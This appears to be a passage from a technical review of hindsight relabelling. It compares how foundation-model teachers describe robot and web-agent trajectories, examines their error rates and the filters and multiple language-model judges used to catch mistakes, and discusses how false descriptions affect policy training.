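*Scaling Robot Policy Learning via Zero-Shot Labeling with Foundation Models* (2024) presents NILS, a system that labels long recordings of a human operator making a robot do one task after another. NILS uses several pretrained models without further training. One lists the objects in the scene, others track how they move and change, and rules use those changes to find where one task ends and the next begins. A language model then writes a description from the list of changes, without seeing the video.

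Human evaluators compared descriptions with video for a few hundred tasks from kitchens, tabletops and washing machines. They judged NILS correct 66% of the time, and 84% when it was given the true start and end of each task, so about half of its errors came from cutting the video in the wrong place. With true boundaries, GPT-4o was correct 51% of the time and Gemini 1.5 16%. Those two models are two years old, so their rates are out of date, but the kinds of mistake are still informative. The models often named the right object but got the sequence of events wrong. They did well on opening and closing, but badly on subtler interactions.

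When a boundary between two trajectories is in the wrong place, part of one is labelled with the other's description. These errors resemble random ones if the cuts fall early as often as late. But if the system always cuts late, and the robot usually closes the drawer after putting the cup in it, many segments that show the drawer closing will be labelled "put the cup in the drawer".

Errors about objects are more systematic. NILS can describe only the objects on its list, so if the list omits the sponge, every trajectory involving the sponge gets a false description or none. Querying the vision-language model on a single frame found 70% of the objects, while combining eight frames found 94%. Without combining frames, description accuracy fell from 66% to 38%. NILS can also confuse similar-looking objects. In a test with a fixed list of 12 kitchen tasks, the language model could name up to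 two. With Gemini, the answer included the right task 80% of the time and named only that task 61% of the time. With GPT-4, the figures were 84% and 77%.

The meaning of "left" and "right" depends on a viewpoint that descriptions rarely state. NILS works out spatial relations from the camera's viewpoint, while the captioning instructions for *GreenWAM* (2026), a model of how robot scenes develop, define left and right from the robot's viewpoint and forbid any mention of the camera. Either convention is fine by itself, but if the camera faces the robot, they give opposite descriptions of the same movement. Combining data from the two systems could create a version of Case C, in which "left" means one thing in one part of the data and the opposite in another.

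Models also report contact and success that didn't happen. In *RoboGaze* (2026), three annotators audited the events that a vision-language model reported in 180 robot clips generated by other models. The annotators didn't know which of two methods had produced each report. For both methods, the most common error was claiming a physical event that the video didn't support. Generated video often breaks the laws of physics, so the error rates may be different for recordings of real robots.

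*Guardian* (2025) trained a vision-language model to judge whether a robot had completed a given task. The model recognised 91% of successes but only 76% of failures. This imbalance matters most early in training, when nearly all the agent's attempts fail. If 100 of 1,000 attempts succeed, at these rates the model would accept 91 successes and 216 failures, so about 70% of the attempts it accepted would be failures. If 500 succeed, the share is 21%. The error rate among accepted attempts can therefore change a lot as the agent improves, even if the model stays the same. This calculation assumes that an agent's own failures are as easy to recognise as those in the test sets, which were partly constructed.

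*Guardian* also checked written plans, catching 88% of those with steps in the wrong order but only 63% of those that named the wrong object. Results on reordered steps were poor in *NavBench*, but that task requires working out the order of events from what a robot saw, which is harder than reading a plan.

Omissions mostly come from inconsistent levels of detail. For example, a recording might show a robot moving a toy mouse and then a plastic egg into a washing machine. "Put the toys in the washing machine" is true of the whole recording but omits which toy moves in each segment. NILS can produce descriptions at either level by grouping more or fewer changes into each one. This gives some control over omissions, but the NILS accuracy test measured only whether a description was correct, so a vague one could pass.

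### Checks that pipelines add

Some pipelines check the descriptions before training on them. *GreenWAM* keeps the caption, which describes what happened, separate from the command that the policy trains on. Automatic checks search each caption for forbidden phrases and for claims of contact or completion that contradict the record of the attempt, which doesn't depend on the captioning model. A language model then turns the caption into one command per phase of the action, and the pipeline accepts the commands only if every phase is present and in the right order. The checks can't catch errors in details that the record leaves out, such as colour.

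Checking with a second model is less reliable. *RoboGaze* has a critic that reviews each reported event. It more than halved unsupported claims compared with the control method, but it also rejected more true events. For hindsight data, this would mean losing correct descriptions, most likely of unusual behaviour.

*Learning Instruction-Following Policies through Open-Ended Instruction Relabeling with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to label an agent's attempts in Craftax, a simple survival game. The model reads the game's text summary of each step, which covers the agent's surroundings, inventory and health, and proposes several instructions that the attempt might have fulfilled. Some of these instructions are inaccurate or misleading, either because the model doesn't know the details of the game or because the attempt is too long for it to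 follow. Zhang and colleagues therefore add instructions generated by fixed rules.

The prompt asks which instruction the attempt follows, so it has the same weakness as the prompt without a "Nothing" option in Xu and colleagues' experiment.

The system also compares embeddings of the proposed instruction and each step of the game, and rewards the instruction as fulfilled only if it is similar enough to at least one step. A low similarity threshold sped up early learning but also rewarded partial completion, which held the agent back later. Learning was slower at first with a high threshold, but the reward signal was clearer. The comparison should remove instructions unrelated to anything in the attempt, but it probably won't remove ones that are easily confused with what happened, since "collect stone" and "place stone" may have similar embeddings.

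The agent, trained without the game's own rewards, learned to complete about ten of the game's 22 standard tasks at least some of the time, while the comparison agents completed fewer than four. Zhang and colleagues measured how well the policy performed but not the share of false instructions, so the result shows that the whole combination works but not how accurate the language model was.

### Mistakes people make when labelling images

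Human descriptions of robot behaviour are seldom audited, because projects usually treat them as correct, but some contain obvious errors. In BridgeV2, a large set of robot demonstrations with crowdsourced labels, one of the instructions is a link to a YouTube video. Label errors have been measured better in image classification, though the labels there come from a fixed list.

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, paid online workers to relabel the CIFAR training images. On CIFAR-10, each image got three labels. Between 17% and 18% of single labels were wrong, as were 9% of majority votes. If the three workers' mistakes had been unrelated and evenly spread over the other classes, the majority would have been wrong only about 6% of the time, so people tend to make the same mistake on the same image. This weakens the case for collecting several descriptions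 of each trajectory and treating them as independent, even when people write them.

Wei and colleagues also found that the errors depended on the individual image as well as its class. For example, a blurred photo of a cat is more likely to be labelled "dog" than a clear one. Networks memorised these errors more readily than artificial ones with the same confusion rates between classes, and robust training methods generally did worse on them. This makes sense for small-loss selection, because the network often makes the same mistake on an image as people do, and the wrong label then has a low loss.

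An earlier study, *Beyond Synthetic Noise* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2020), reached a partly different conclusion about errors in web data. It replaced a controlled share of correctly labelled images with wrong results from web searches. These errors harmed ordinary training less than random flips at the same rate. But networks' tendency to learn correct examples first was less clear, and methods that worked well on random flips didn't necessarily work well on web errors. A wrong search result usually has something in common with the right ones, which makes it less damaging but harder to find.

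A teacher's confusable errors may behave the same way. The label "Place the bottle in the box", written for a trajectory that only picks the bottle up, still teaches the policy to reach for the bottle, and its loss is close to a true description's. Good pretrained features may matter more than the noise-handling method, since Zhu and colleagues' linear classifier did so well on the relabelled CIFAR images.

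### Description accuracy and policy success

A teacher that describes behaviour more accurately doesn't always produce a better policy. *Grounding Hindsight Instructions in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* compared two teachers for a simulated robot arm that has to touch one of two objects. In Hindsight Expert Instruction Replay (HEIR), a program reads the simulator's state and names the object the robot touched by mistake, so its descriptions are always true. The other teacher, HIPSS, is a network that learns from the agent's successes, as in HIGhER, and gets 70% to 85% of the words right on held-out successes. In the hardest setting, with nine colours and three shapes, the agent succeeded about 65% of the time with HIPSS, 40% without relabelling and 30% with HEIR.

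The paper suggests that HIPSS did better because its descriptions were more varied and its errors made the policy more robust. It's doubtful that the errors helped. Each shape has three names in this environment, so "block" presumably counts as an error when the request said "box", although the description is true. In the easier settings the two teachers gave similar results, and each condition had only five runs. The paper also suggests, more convincingly, that the agent sometimes understands the request but moves badly, and that relabelling then rewards the clumsy movement even if the description is accurate.

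The policies trained on NILS descriptions are also hard to interpret. On a real robot, a policy trained with them succeeded in 19 of 30 attempts, and one trained with crowdsourced labels in 18. In simulation, where both policies rarely completed a task, they differed more in how often the robot grasped the right object:

| Task | NILS descriptions | Crowdsourced labels |
|---|---|---|
| Spoon on tablecloth | 43.1% | 37.9% |
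| Carrot on plate | 12.5% | 40.3% |
| Eggplant in basket | 33.3% | 27.8% |

NILS did slightly better on two tasks and much worse on the carrot task. One possible explanation is a high error rate on the objects in that task, for example if NILS regularly misnamed the carrot or the plate. There are no accuracy figures for individual objects to test this, and such a problem might not show up in an average accuracy of 66% or 84%.

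Even true descriptions can make a policy worse. Xiao and colleagues also replaced words in the existing instructions with synonyms, without looking at the images. Most of the results should still have been true, though some synonyms were odd, such as "chalice" for "bowl". Success fell from 42.5% to 27.5%, close to the 30.0% with instructions that GPT-3 made up without seeing the scene. A drop in success after a change of teacher therefore does not prove that the new teacher makes more errors.

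All these comparisons change several things at once, because a different teacher also uses different words, gives more or less detail and often describes a different number of trajectories. To isolate the effect of errors, one could take a single teacher's descriptions, have people watch the full videos and correct only the false ones, then train one policy on the original descriptions and a second on the corrected ones. A third policy could train on a version with the same number of false descriptions, produced by random reassignment. The difference between the first and third policies would show how much worse, or better, real mistakes are than the random ones used in most experiments.

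## Filtering and reweighting in pipelines for language-model agents

Language-model agents act by writing text, such as a command to click on a web page or call a search tool, and most of what they observe is also text. Another language model can therefore read a whole trajectory, describe it and check the description. Papers on several pipelines that do this report how the agent's success changes when a filter is removed. These ablations come closest to testing filters on real hindsight descriptions, because the errors are the teacher's own, although each ablation changes more than the error rate.

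### How AgentHER filters descriptions

*AgentHER*, a preprint by a single author, Liang Ding, relabels failed attempts at web and tool-use tasks. The web tasks come from WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on sites for shopping, discussion, software projects and maps. An agent built on GPT-3.5 produced 3,000 failed trajectories, and each goes through five steps:

1. A failure detector identifies the type of failure, decides whether the trajectory contains anything usable, and gives it a severity weight $w$ between 0 and 1, with lower weights for worse failures. Trajectories with a weight below 0.3, such as those with invented observations, drop out.
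2. An extractor lists what the agent achieved and which facts it found, using only what the observations show.
3. A small language model, gpt-4o-mini, turns this list into a new goal that the trajectory would fulfil, and rates its own confidence from 0 to 1.
4. If the confidence is at least 0.5, a different model, Qwen2.5-72B, reads the new goal and the trajectory and also has to give a confidence of at least 0.5. If it doesn't, the first model writes another goal, up to three in total.
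5. The agent trains on the trajectory with the new goal, and the loss is multiplied by $w$.

The agent also goes through a round of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the trajectory given the new goal relative to its probability given the original request.

The severity weight measures how badly the agent failed at the original request, which has little to do with whether the new description is true. The robot that knocked over the jug might get a low weight even if the new description of what it did is accurate.

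If no goal passes both checks, step 4 of the published algorithm falls back on the best goal that the first model rated between 0.4 and 0.5, which the second model hasn't checked. A goal rated 0.45 can therefore enter training without a second check, while the algorithm discards a goal rated 0.9 if it fails that check. The retries also give a bad trajectory several chances to pass. If each false goal has a 20% chance of passing both checks, three independent attempts have a 49% chance of producing at least one that passes.

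One of the preprint's worked examples suggests that both models can approve a doubtful goal. The agent was originally asked to search a software project for all of a user's open issues that had gone 30 days without an update. It found 11 open issues, filtered for those updated in the last 30 days, got eight, and reported "8 open issues, all recent, no stale issues found". On these numbers, the other three issues were the answer. The new goal asks for a list of all the user's open issues with their labels and dates. The agent's final answer doesn't contain that list and has the wrong count, yet the models approved the goal with confidences of 0.86 and 0.91. The reason given was that the trajectory returned all 11 issues, which is true of the web page but not of the agent's answer.

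The new goals can also be vaguer than the requests they replace. In another example, the agent had to find a Michelin-starred Italian restaurant in Hangzhou with a vegan menu and late opening on Sundays. The new goal is to find the best-rated Italian restaurant with a vegan menu, along with its opening hours. Dropping whichever condition the agent failed to meet is an easy way to make a goal fit the trajectory. The first model is prompted to write goals as complex as the originals, but the second model only checks whether the trajectory fulfils the goal, so it won't reject a goal for omitting a condition.

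### Success at different error rates

Three PhD students rated samples of 200 relabelled pairs without seeing the original requests. The table shows the error rates they found and the success rate of Qwen2.5-7B, the model Ding trained, on 200 WebArena tasks that didn't overlap with the training tasks.

| Setup | False descriptions | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Two judges, different models | 2.9% | 26.5% |
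| Two judges, different models, no DPO | 2.9% | 24.0% |
| Two judges, same model | 4.4% | 26.0% |
| One judge | 5.9% | 25.7% |
| No confidence filter | 15.0% | 22.3% |
| Random goals | Not rated | 20.4% |
| Successful attempts only | – | 17.8% |

Success falls as the error rate rises, but the rows also differ in other ways. One judge accepted 2,341 of the 3,000 trajectories, while two judges from different models accepted 2,144. Removing the confidence filter lets in even more pairs, and many of the extra ones probably come from trajectories that are hard to describe. Removing DPO lowers success by 2.5 points without changing any descriptions, and this drop is about three times the difference between using one judge and two.

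The smaller differences are also unreliable. On 200 tasks, a difference of 0.8 points is fewer than two tasks, even with each figure averaged over three training runs. The error rates of 2.9% and 5.9% come from four false pairs out of 137 and ten out of 169, and their 95% intervals (1.1–7.3% and 3.2–10.5%) overlap a lot. The drop to 22.3% without the confidence filter amounts to about eight tasks, so it is more likely to be real.

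The figures also changed between versions of the preprint. An earlier version gave an error rate of 2.3% for two judges that were apparently the same model, and the later version gives 4.4%. Both versions report 27.8% success on all 812 tasks for their best two-judge setup, although the second judge is different. Until another group reproduces these results, the direction of the effects deserves more trust than their size.

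In the control condition, which paired each trajectory with a random goal, success was still 2.6 points higher than with successful attempts alone, about 30% of the full pipeline's gain. Those trajectories presumably taught the agent how the sites work and what a valid action looks like, whatever the goal was. An agent that largely ignores its instructions, as some robot policies do, would get this part of the benefit however many of its labels were wrong. The other 70% of the gain depended on the goals, on DPO or on the filters.

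Training on the failures with their original requests gave 13.9%, which is worse than training with random goals. This may be because random goals add scattered errors that mostly cancel, while the original requests consistently pair a kind of request with a failure to fulfil it. But it isn't clear whether this control also included the successful attempts, so perhaps the gap simply reflects a difference in training data.

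The filters also reject many correct descriptions. Of the 31 pairs in the sample that the single judge rejected, the raters found 12 (38.7%) valid. The other 19 were false, as were ten of the 169 pairs it accepted, so the judge rejected 19 of 29 false descriptions. The unfiltered error rate would then be 14.5%, close to the 15.0% in the table. The count of rejected pairs is somewhat uncertain, because a footnote in the earlier version describes the whole sample as accepted pairs.

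### How much harm a false pair can do

*AgentHER* includes a bound for imperfect judges. Let $p$ be the precision, meaning the share of accepted pairs whose descriptions are true. Suppose that a true pair improves the agent by $\Delta$ and a false one harms it by at most $\varepsilon$. The average effect of an accepted pair is then positive if

$$p\,\Delta - (1-p)\,\varepsilon > 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \varepsilon < \frac{p}{1-p}\,\Delta$$

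At a precision of 0.971, 1,000 accepted pairs include 971 true ones and 29 false ones, so relabelling helps unless a false pair does more than about 33 times as much harm as a true pair does good. With one judge, the precision is 0.941 and this limit is about 16 times. Without the confidence filter, the limit would still be between five and six times.

The bound assumes that the judge's errors are independent and that the harm from each false pair has a fixed limit, so the total harm is a sum. If the 29 false pairs are spread over 29 kinds of request, and each kind also has 30 true pairs, the agent will probably learn all 29 correctly. If all 29 concern requests to sort products by price, and no true pairs do, the agent will learn to sort them wrongly every time. The harm from one false pair therefore depends on how many others repeat the same mistake.

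Even then, the bound could hold, because the average gain can be positive while the agent fails at every request of one kind. If 3% of users' requests are for products sorted by price, failing at all of them lowers overall success by at most three percentage points, and the rest of the relabelled data may add more than that.

The bound only compares relabelling with no relabelling, but the same reasoning can show when a second judge is worth having. Applying the raters' error rates to all the accepted pairs gives about 138 false and 2,203 true pairs with one judge, and about 62 false and 2,082 true pairs with two. The second judge removes 76 false pairs and 121 true ones, which is worthwhile if a false pair does more than 1.6 times as much harm as a true pair does good. If the 0.8-point improvement is real and comes only from the filtering, false pairs in this experiment do at least that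 much harm.

### Labelling every goal in a trajectory

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Spinning Straw into Gold*, present a different pipeline called Hindsight Supervised Learning (HSL), which they tested mainly on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. The agent is a small language model with about one billion parameters, and the teacher is one with 70 billion. HSL works as follows:

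1. The agent attempts a request from the training set.
2. The teacher goes through the trajectory and lists every goal the agent achieved on the way, whether or not the agent also fulfilled the request. The goals have to fit one of six templates, such as putting a clean object in some place.
3. For each goal, the pipeline cuts off the trajectory at the step where the agent achieved it.
4. The teacher marks each action as relevant or irrelevant to that goal.
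5. The agent trains to reproduce the relevant actions. The irrelevant ones stay in the history that the agent reads but don't count towards the loss.

HSL keeps only the latest 100 relabelled pairs, so the data reflect the agent's recent behaviour. These pairs get 30% of the weight in the loss, and ordinary demonstrations get the other 70%. Unlike ADEL, HSL therefore has some protection if the teacher consistently mislabels a behaviour, because the agent still sees correct examples of that goal, provided the demonstrations cover it.

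A theorem in the paper bounds how far the agent's choices can be from an expert's, averaged over the situations the agent encounters. The bound gets lower as the agent fits the demonstrations and the relabelled pairs better, though fitting the relabelled pairs helps less if they seldom cover the situations an expert would encounter. The bound also includes the difference between the behaviour in the relabelled pairs and what an expert would do for the same goals, which more training can't reduce. Clumsy actions increase this difference. False descriptions also increase it, because the theorem treats a goal as achieved whenever the teacher lists it.

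The theorem explains the design but guarantees little in practice. Its bound multiplies the difference between relabelled and expert behaviour by $2(T_{\max}-1)$, where $T_{\max}$ is the maximum number of steps. For ALFWorld's 40 steps, this factor is 78. The bounded quantity can't exceed 1, so the theorem is uninformative unless the difference is less than about 1.3%. The last step of the proof also drops a constant of 1/4, which is large relative to a maximum of 1.

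The experiments provide better evidence. The table shows success in rooms that didn't appear in training, for different numbers of demonstrations.

| Training | 800 | 1,600 | More than 3,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 55.2% | 64.2% | 78.4% |
| Full HSL | 83.6% | 96.3% | 97.8% |
| HSL without masking | 58.2% | 82.1% | 90.3% |
| HSL with equal weights | 80.0% | 88.1% | 93.3% |
| HSL on failures only, final goal only | 67.9% | 72.4% | 70.2% |

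With 800 demonstrations, masking the irrelevant actions accounts for nearly all of the gain. Li and colleagues suggest that a weak agent often wanders pointlessly, for example by repeatedly visiting the same cupboard, and that without masking it learns to wander. Masking doesn't alter the descriptions, and the same teacher wrote them in both conditions, so their error rate was probably similar. The 25-point difference therefore came mostly from the quality of the actions. Trajectories in which the agent repeats itself were also a problem for *AgentHER*, which keeps every action. On WebArena, it accepted only 21.5% of them, compared with 78.4% of other trajectories.

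Weighting had a smaller effect, between 3.6 and 8.2 points in new rooms and at most 2.9 in familiar ones. Some of this may be chance, since results in new rooms had a standard deviation of 4.3 points across three runs of training on demonstrations alone.

The most surprising result is in the last row. With the full set of demonstrations, relabelling only the final goals of failed attempts did worse than not relabelling at all. Li and colleagues point out that a stronger agent fails less often, so there is less to relabel, but that would explain a small gain, not a loss. Perhaps the store contained only a few unusual failures, which training reused many times. Ding's pipeline also relabels only failures, but it had a fixed supply of 3,000 from a different agent, so this problem wouldn't have arisen in the same way.

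### What HSL's weights reward

Li and colleagues checked 200 of the teacher's relabelled pairs by hand and found 180 correct, an error rate of 10%. This is more than three times the rate in Ding's best setup, yet the agent succeeded more than 95% of the time. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, and HSL had demonstrations for all six kinds of goal.

The weights could have changed how much those errors mattered. HSL draws each pair with a probability proportional to

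$$w = \left(\frac{n}{T}\right)^{\alpha} n$$

where $n$ is the number of relevant actions, $T$ is the total number of actions up to the goal, and $\alpha$ is 0.8. The ratio $n/T$ favours direct routes to the goal, and the extra factor $n$ favours goals that take more steps, because easy goals would otherwise dominate the data. Some examples:

| Pair | Relevant actions | All actions | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
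| True description, direct route | 8 | 8 | 8.0 |
| True description, much wandering | 8 | 32 | 2.6 |
| True description, easy goal | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |
| False description, every action marked relevant | 8 | 8 | 8.0 |
| False description, few actions marked relevant | 1 | 8 | 0.2 |

The weights mainly penalise clumsiness. They also suppress descriptions unrelated to the trajectory, because the teacher should identify few relevant actions for them. But a confusable error can get the highest weight in the table.

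One of the paper's examples contains an error of this kind. The agent picks up a tomato, goes to the fridge and cools the tomato, and the teacher gives the goal as "put a cool tomato in fridge". The agent never put the tomato in the fridge. The teacher marks all three actions in the printed excerpt as relevant, which is reasonable because anyone who wanted a cool tomato in the fridge would have to do them. The relevance question is whether each action helps towards the goal, so the answers can't show that the last action needed is missing. The same model also writes the goal and marks the actions, so if it treats cooling something with the fridge as leaving it there, it will repeat that error when it marks the actions.

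This could easily be a systematic error. Every time the agent cools something and then stops, the teacher may add a placement that didn't happen, and the agent would learn to stop one step early.

The error rate of 10% comes from a random sample of pairs, but training doesn't draw pairs evenly. False pairs make up 18% of what the agent trains on if their average weight is twice that of true pairs, and about 5% if it is half. The 200 checked pairs already have weights, so calculating the weighted error rate would take no further labelling.

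In PlanCraft, a Minecraft crafting benchmark that Li and colleagues also used, the pipeline reads the crafted item from the game's output, so a language model can't get it wrong, and the teacher only has to work out the recipe. HSL raised success there from 70.0% to 75.1%, a smaller gain than on ALFWorld, probably because a crafting attempt offers fewer other goals to find.

### Round trips and other web-agent pipelines

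*BAGEL* (Murty, Manning and colleagues, 2024) uses a false description as the starting point for a new attempt. A language model explores a website without instructions and then describes what it did. If a filter rejects the pair of trajectory and description, the model tries to carry out its own description and then describes the resulting trajectory. This repeats until the filter accepts a pair, for up to five rounds. PaLM 2 explores, describes, acts and filters, with a different prompt for each role.

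The accepted pairs serve as examples in the agent's prompt, and the model's parameters don't change. On the ten hardest of a set of simple web tasks, the average score was 46.8 without examples, 53.0 with one round of labelling and filtering, and 61.0 with several rounds. When Murty and colleagues removed by hand the false pairs that the model's own filter had missed, the score rose by another seven points, almost as much as the eight gained from the extra rounds.

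They also shuffled the instructions among the examples on a question-answering benchmark. The score was 40.9 without examples, 41.4 with shuffled ones and 42.2 with correctly paired ones. These differences are small but fit the result with random goals in *AgentHER*, since valid action sequences helped a little even with the wrong instructions.

Round trips correct only the mistakes that the model makes inconsistently. Suppose the model always takes a star icon for a "like" button. It clicks the star and describes this as liking the post. When told to like the post, it clicks the star again, so the filter, which is the same model, accepts the description. The swap of left and right in Case B would pass the filter for the same reason. ADEL's simulated teacher also kept descriptions that a model could follow to reproduce a similar trajectory, so it has the same weakness wherever its two models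 share a mistake.

Some recent pipelines keep the original request and filter the attempts. If a failed attempt passes the filter, the request becomes a false description of it, because the agent trains as if it had fulfilled the request. *WebSTAR* (2025) keeps 13,338 trajectories that a model judged successful. Another model then grades every step from 0 to 10. The agent trains only on the high-scoring steps but still reads the others as history, much as in HSL. *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar pair of filters for agents that operate graphical interfaces. The first removes failed or incomplete trajectories, and its results matched human checks on 94% of a sample of 320. The second excludes repeated steps from the loss.

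As with *Guardian*, the share of failures among the accepted trajectories also depends on how often the agent succeeds. The Xiaomi pipeline collects its trajectories with a strong existing agent, partly so that fewer of them fail. Hindsight relabelling can't avoid failures this way because its purpose is to make use of them.

*SynthAgent* (2025) changes the trajectory to fit the task by removing unnecessary steps or reordering steps. Removing a pointless click may be safe, but web pages change in response to actions, so an edited trajectory can show a sequence that would not have worked on the real site. Hindsight relabelling avoids this risk because it changes only the task description.

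### How much a second judge adds

*SynthAgent* also used three language models to rate its data. Their scores differed, but all three ranked the competing methods in the same order. This agreement supports the ranking, but it is weaker evidence that individual pairs are correct, because the three models may fail to detect the same errors.

Two recent studies measured how often language-model judges make the same mistakes, although neither used descriptions of trajectories. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average was 0.39. A standard formula converts the number of judges $k$ and the average correlation $\rho$ into an equivalent number of independent judges:

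$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

The ten judges are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and the nine to about 2.2. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas we would expect less than one such item if their errors were independent. In about half of those shared mistakes, the judges saw a contradiction where there was none, so the errors were systematic as well as shared.

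Suppose a pipeline has two judges, 150 of 1,000 proposed descriptions are false, and each judge accepts a false description 20% of the time. One judge alone accepts 30 of the false descriptions. The table shows how many both judges accept.

| Correlation between the judges' errors | False descriptions that both accept |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 |
| 0.21 | 11 |
| 0.39 | 15 |
| 1 (the judges always agree) | 30 |

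The ratings in *AgentHER* are consistent with this. Adding a second judge that used the same model reduced the error rate from 5.9% to 4.4%, and adding one that used a different model reduced it to 2.9%, though the samples are too small to be sure of the difference. Choosing a different company's model may not be enough, because Hossain and colleagues found stronger dependence among the most accurate judges, including judges from different providers. Better models should make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to catch with another model.

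An average correlation can also obscure shared errors that are concentrated in one kind of task. Two judges' errors might be nearly independent on most trajectories, yet both judges might be wrong every time an agent cools something in a fridge. The second judge would then remove none of the first judge's errors on that task, however well it does elsewhere.

Co-teaching's two networks likewise correct each other only where their mistakes differ. Because they train on the same noisy labels, both will learn any error that is regular enough. Language-model judges don't train on the pairs they check, so they don't become more alike in this way. They also have prior knowledge of the words, so a judge could catch the exchange in Case B if it doesn't make the same mistake.

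Hossain and colleagues recommend using trusted examples to decide how to combine judges' votes. For hindsight descriptions, because disagreements between the judges can't reveal errors they share, the most useful pairs to check by hand are ones that both judges accepted, including some from every kind of task. A record from the environment, such as the contents of the fridge at the end of the episode, would be a better second check than another language model for any claim it covers.
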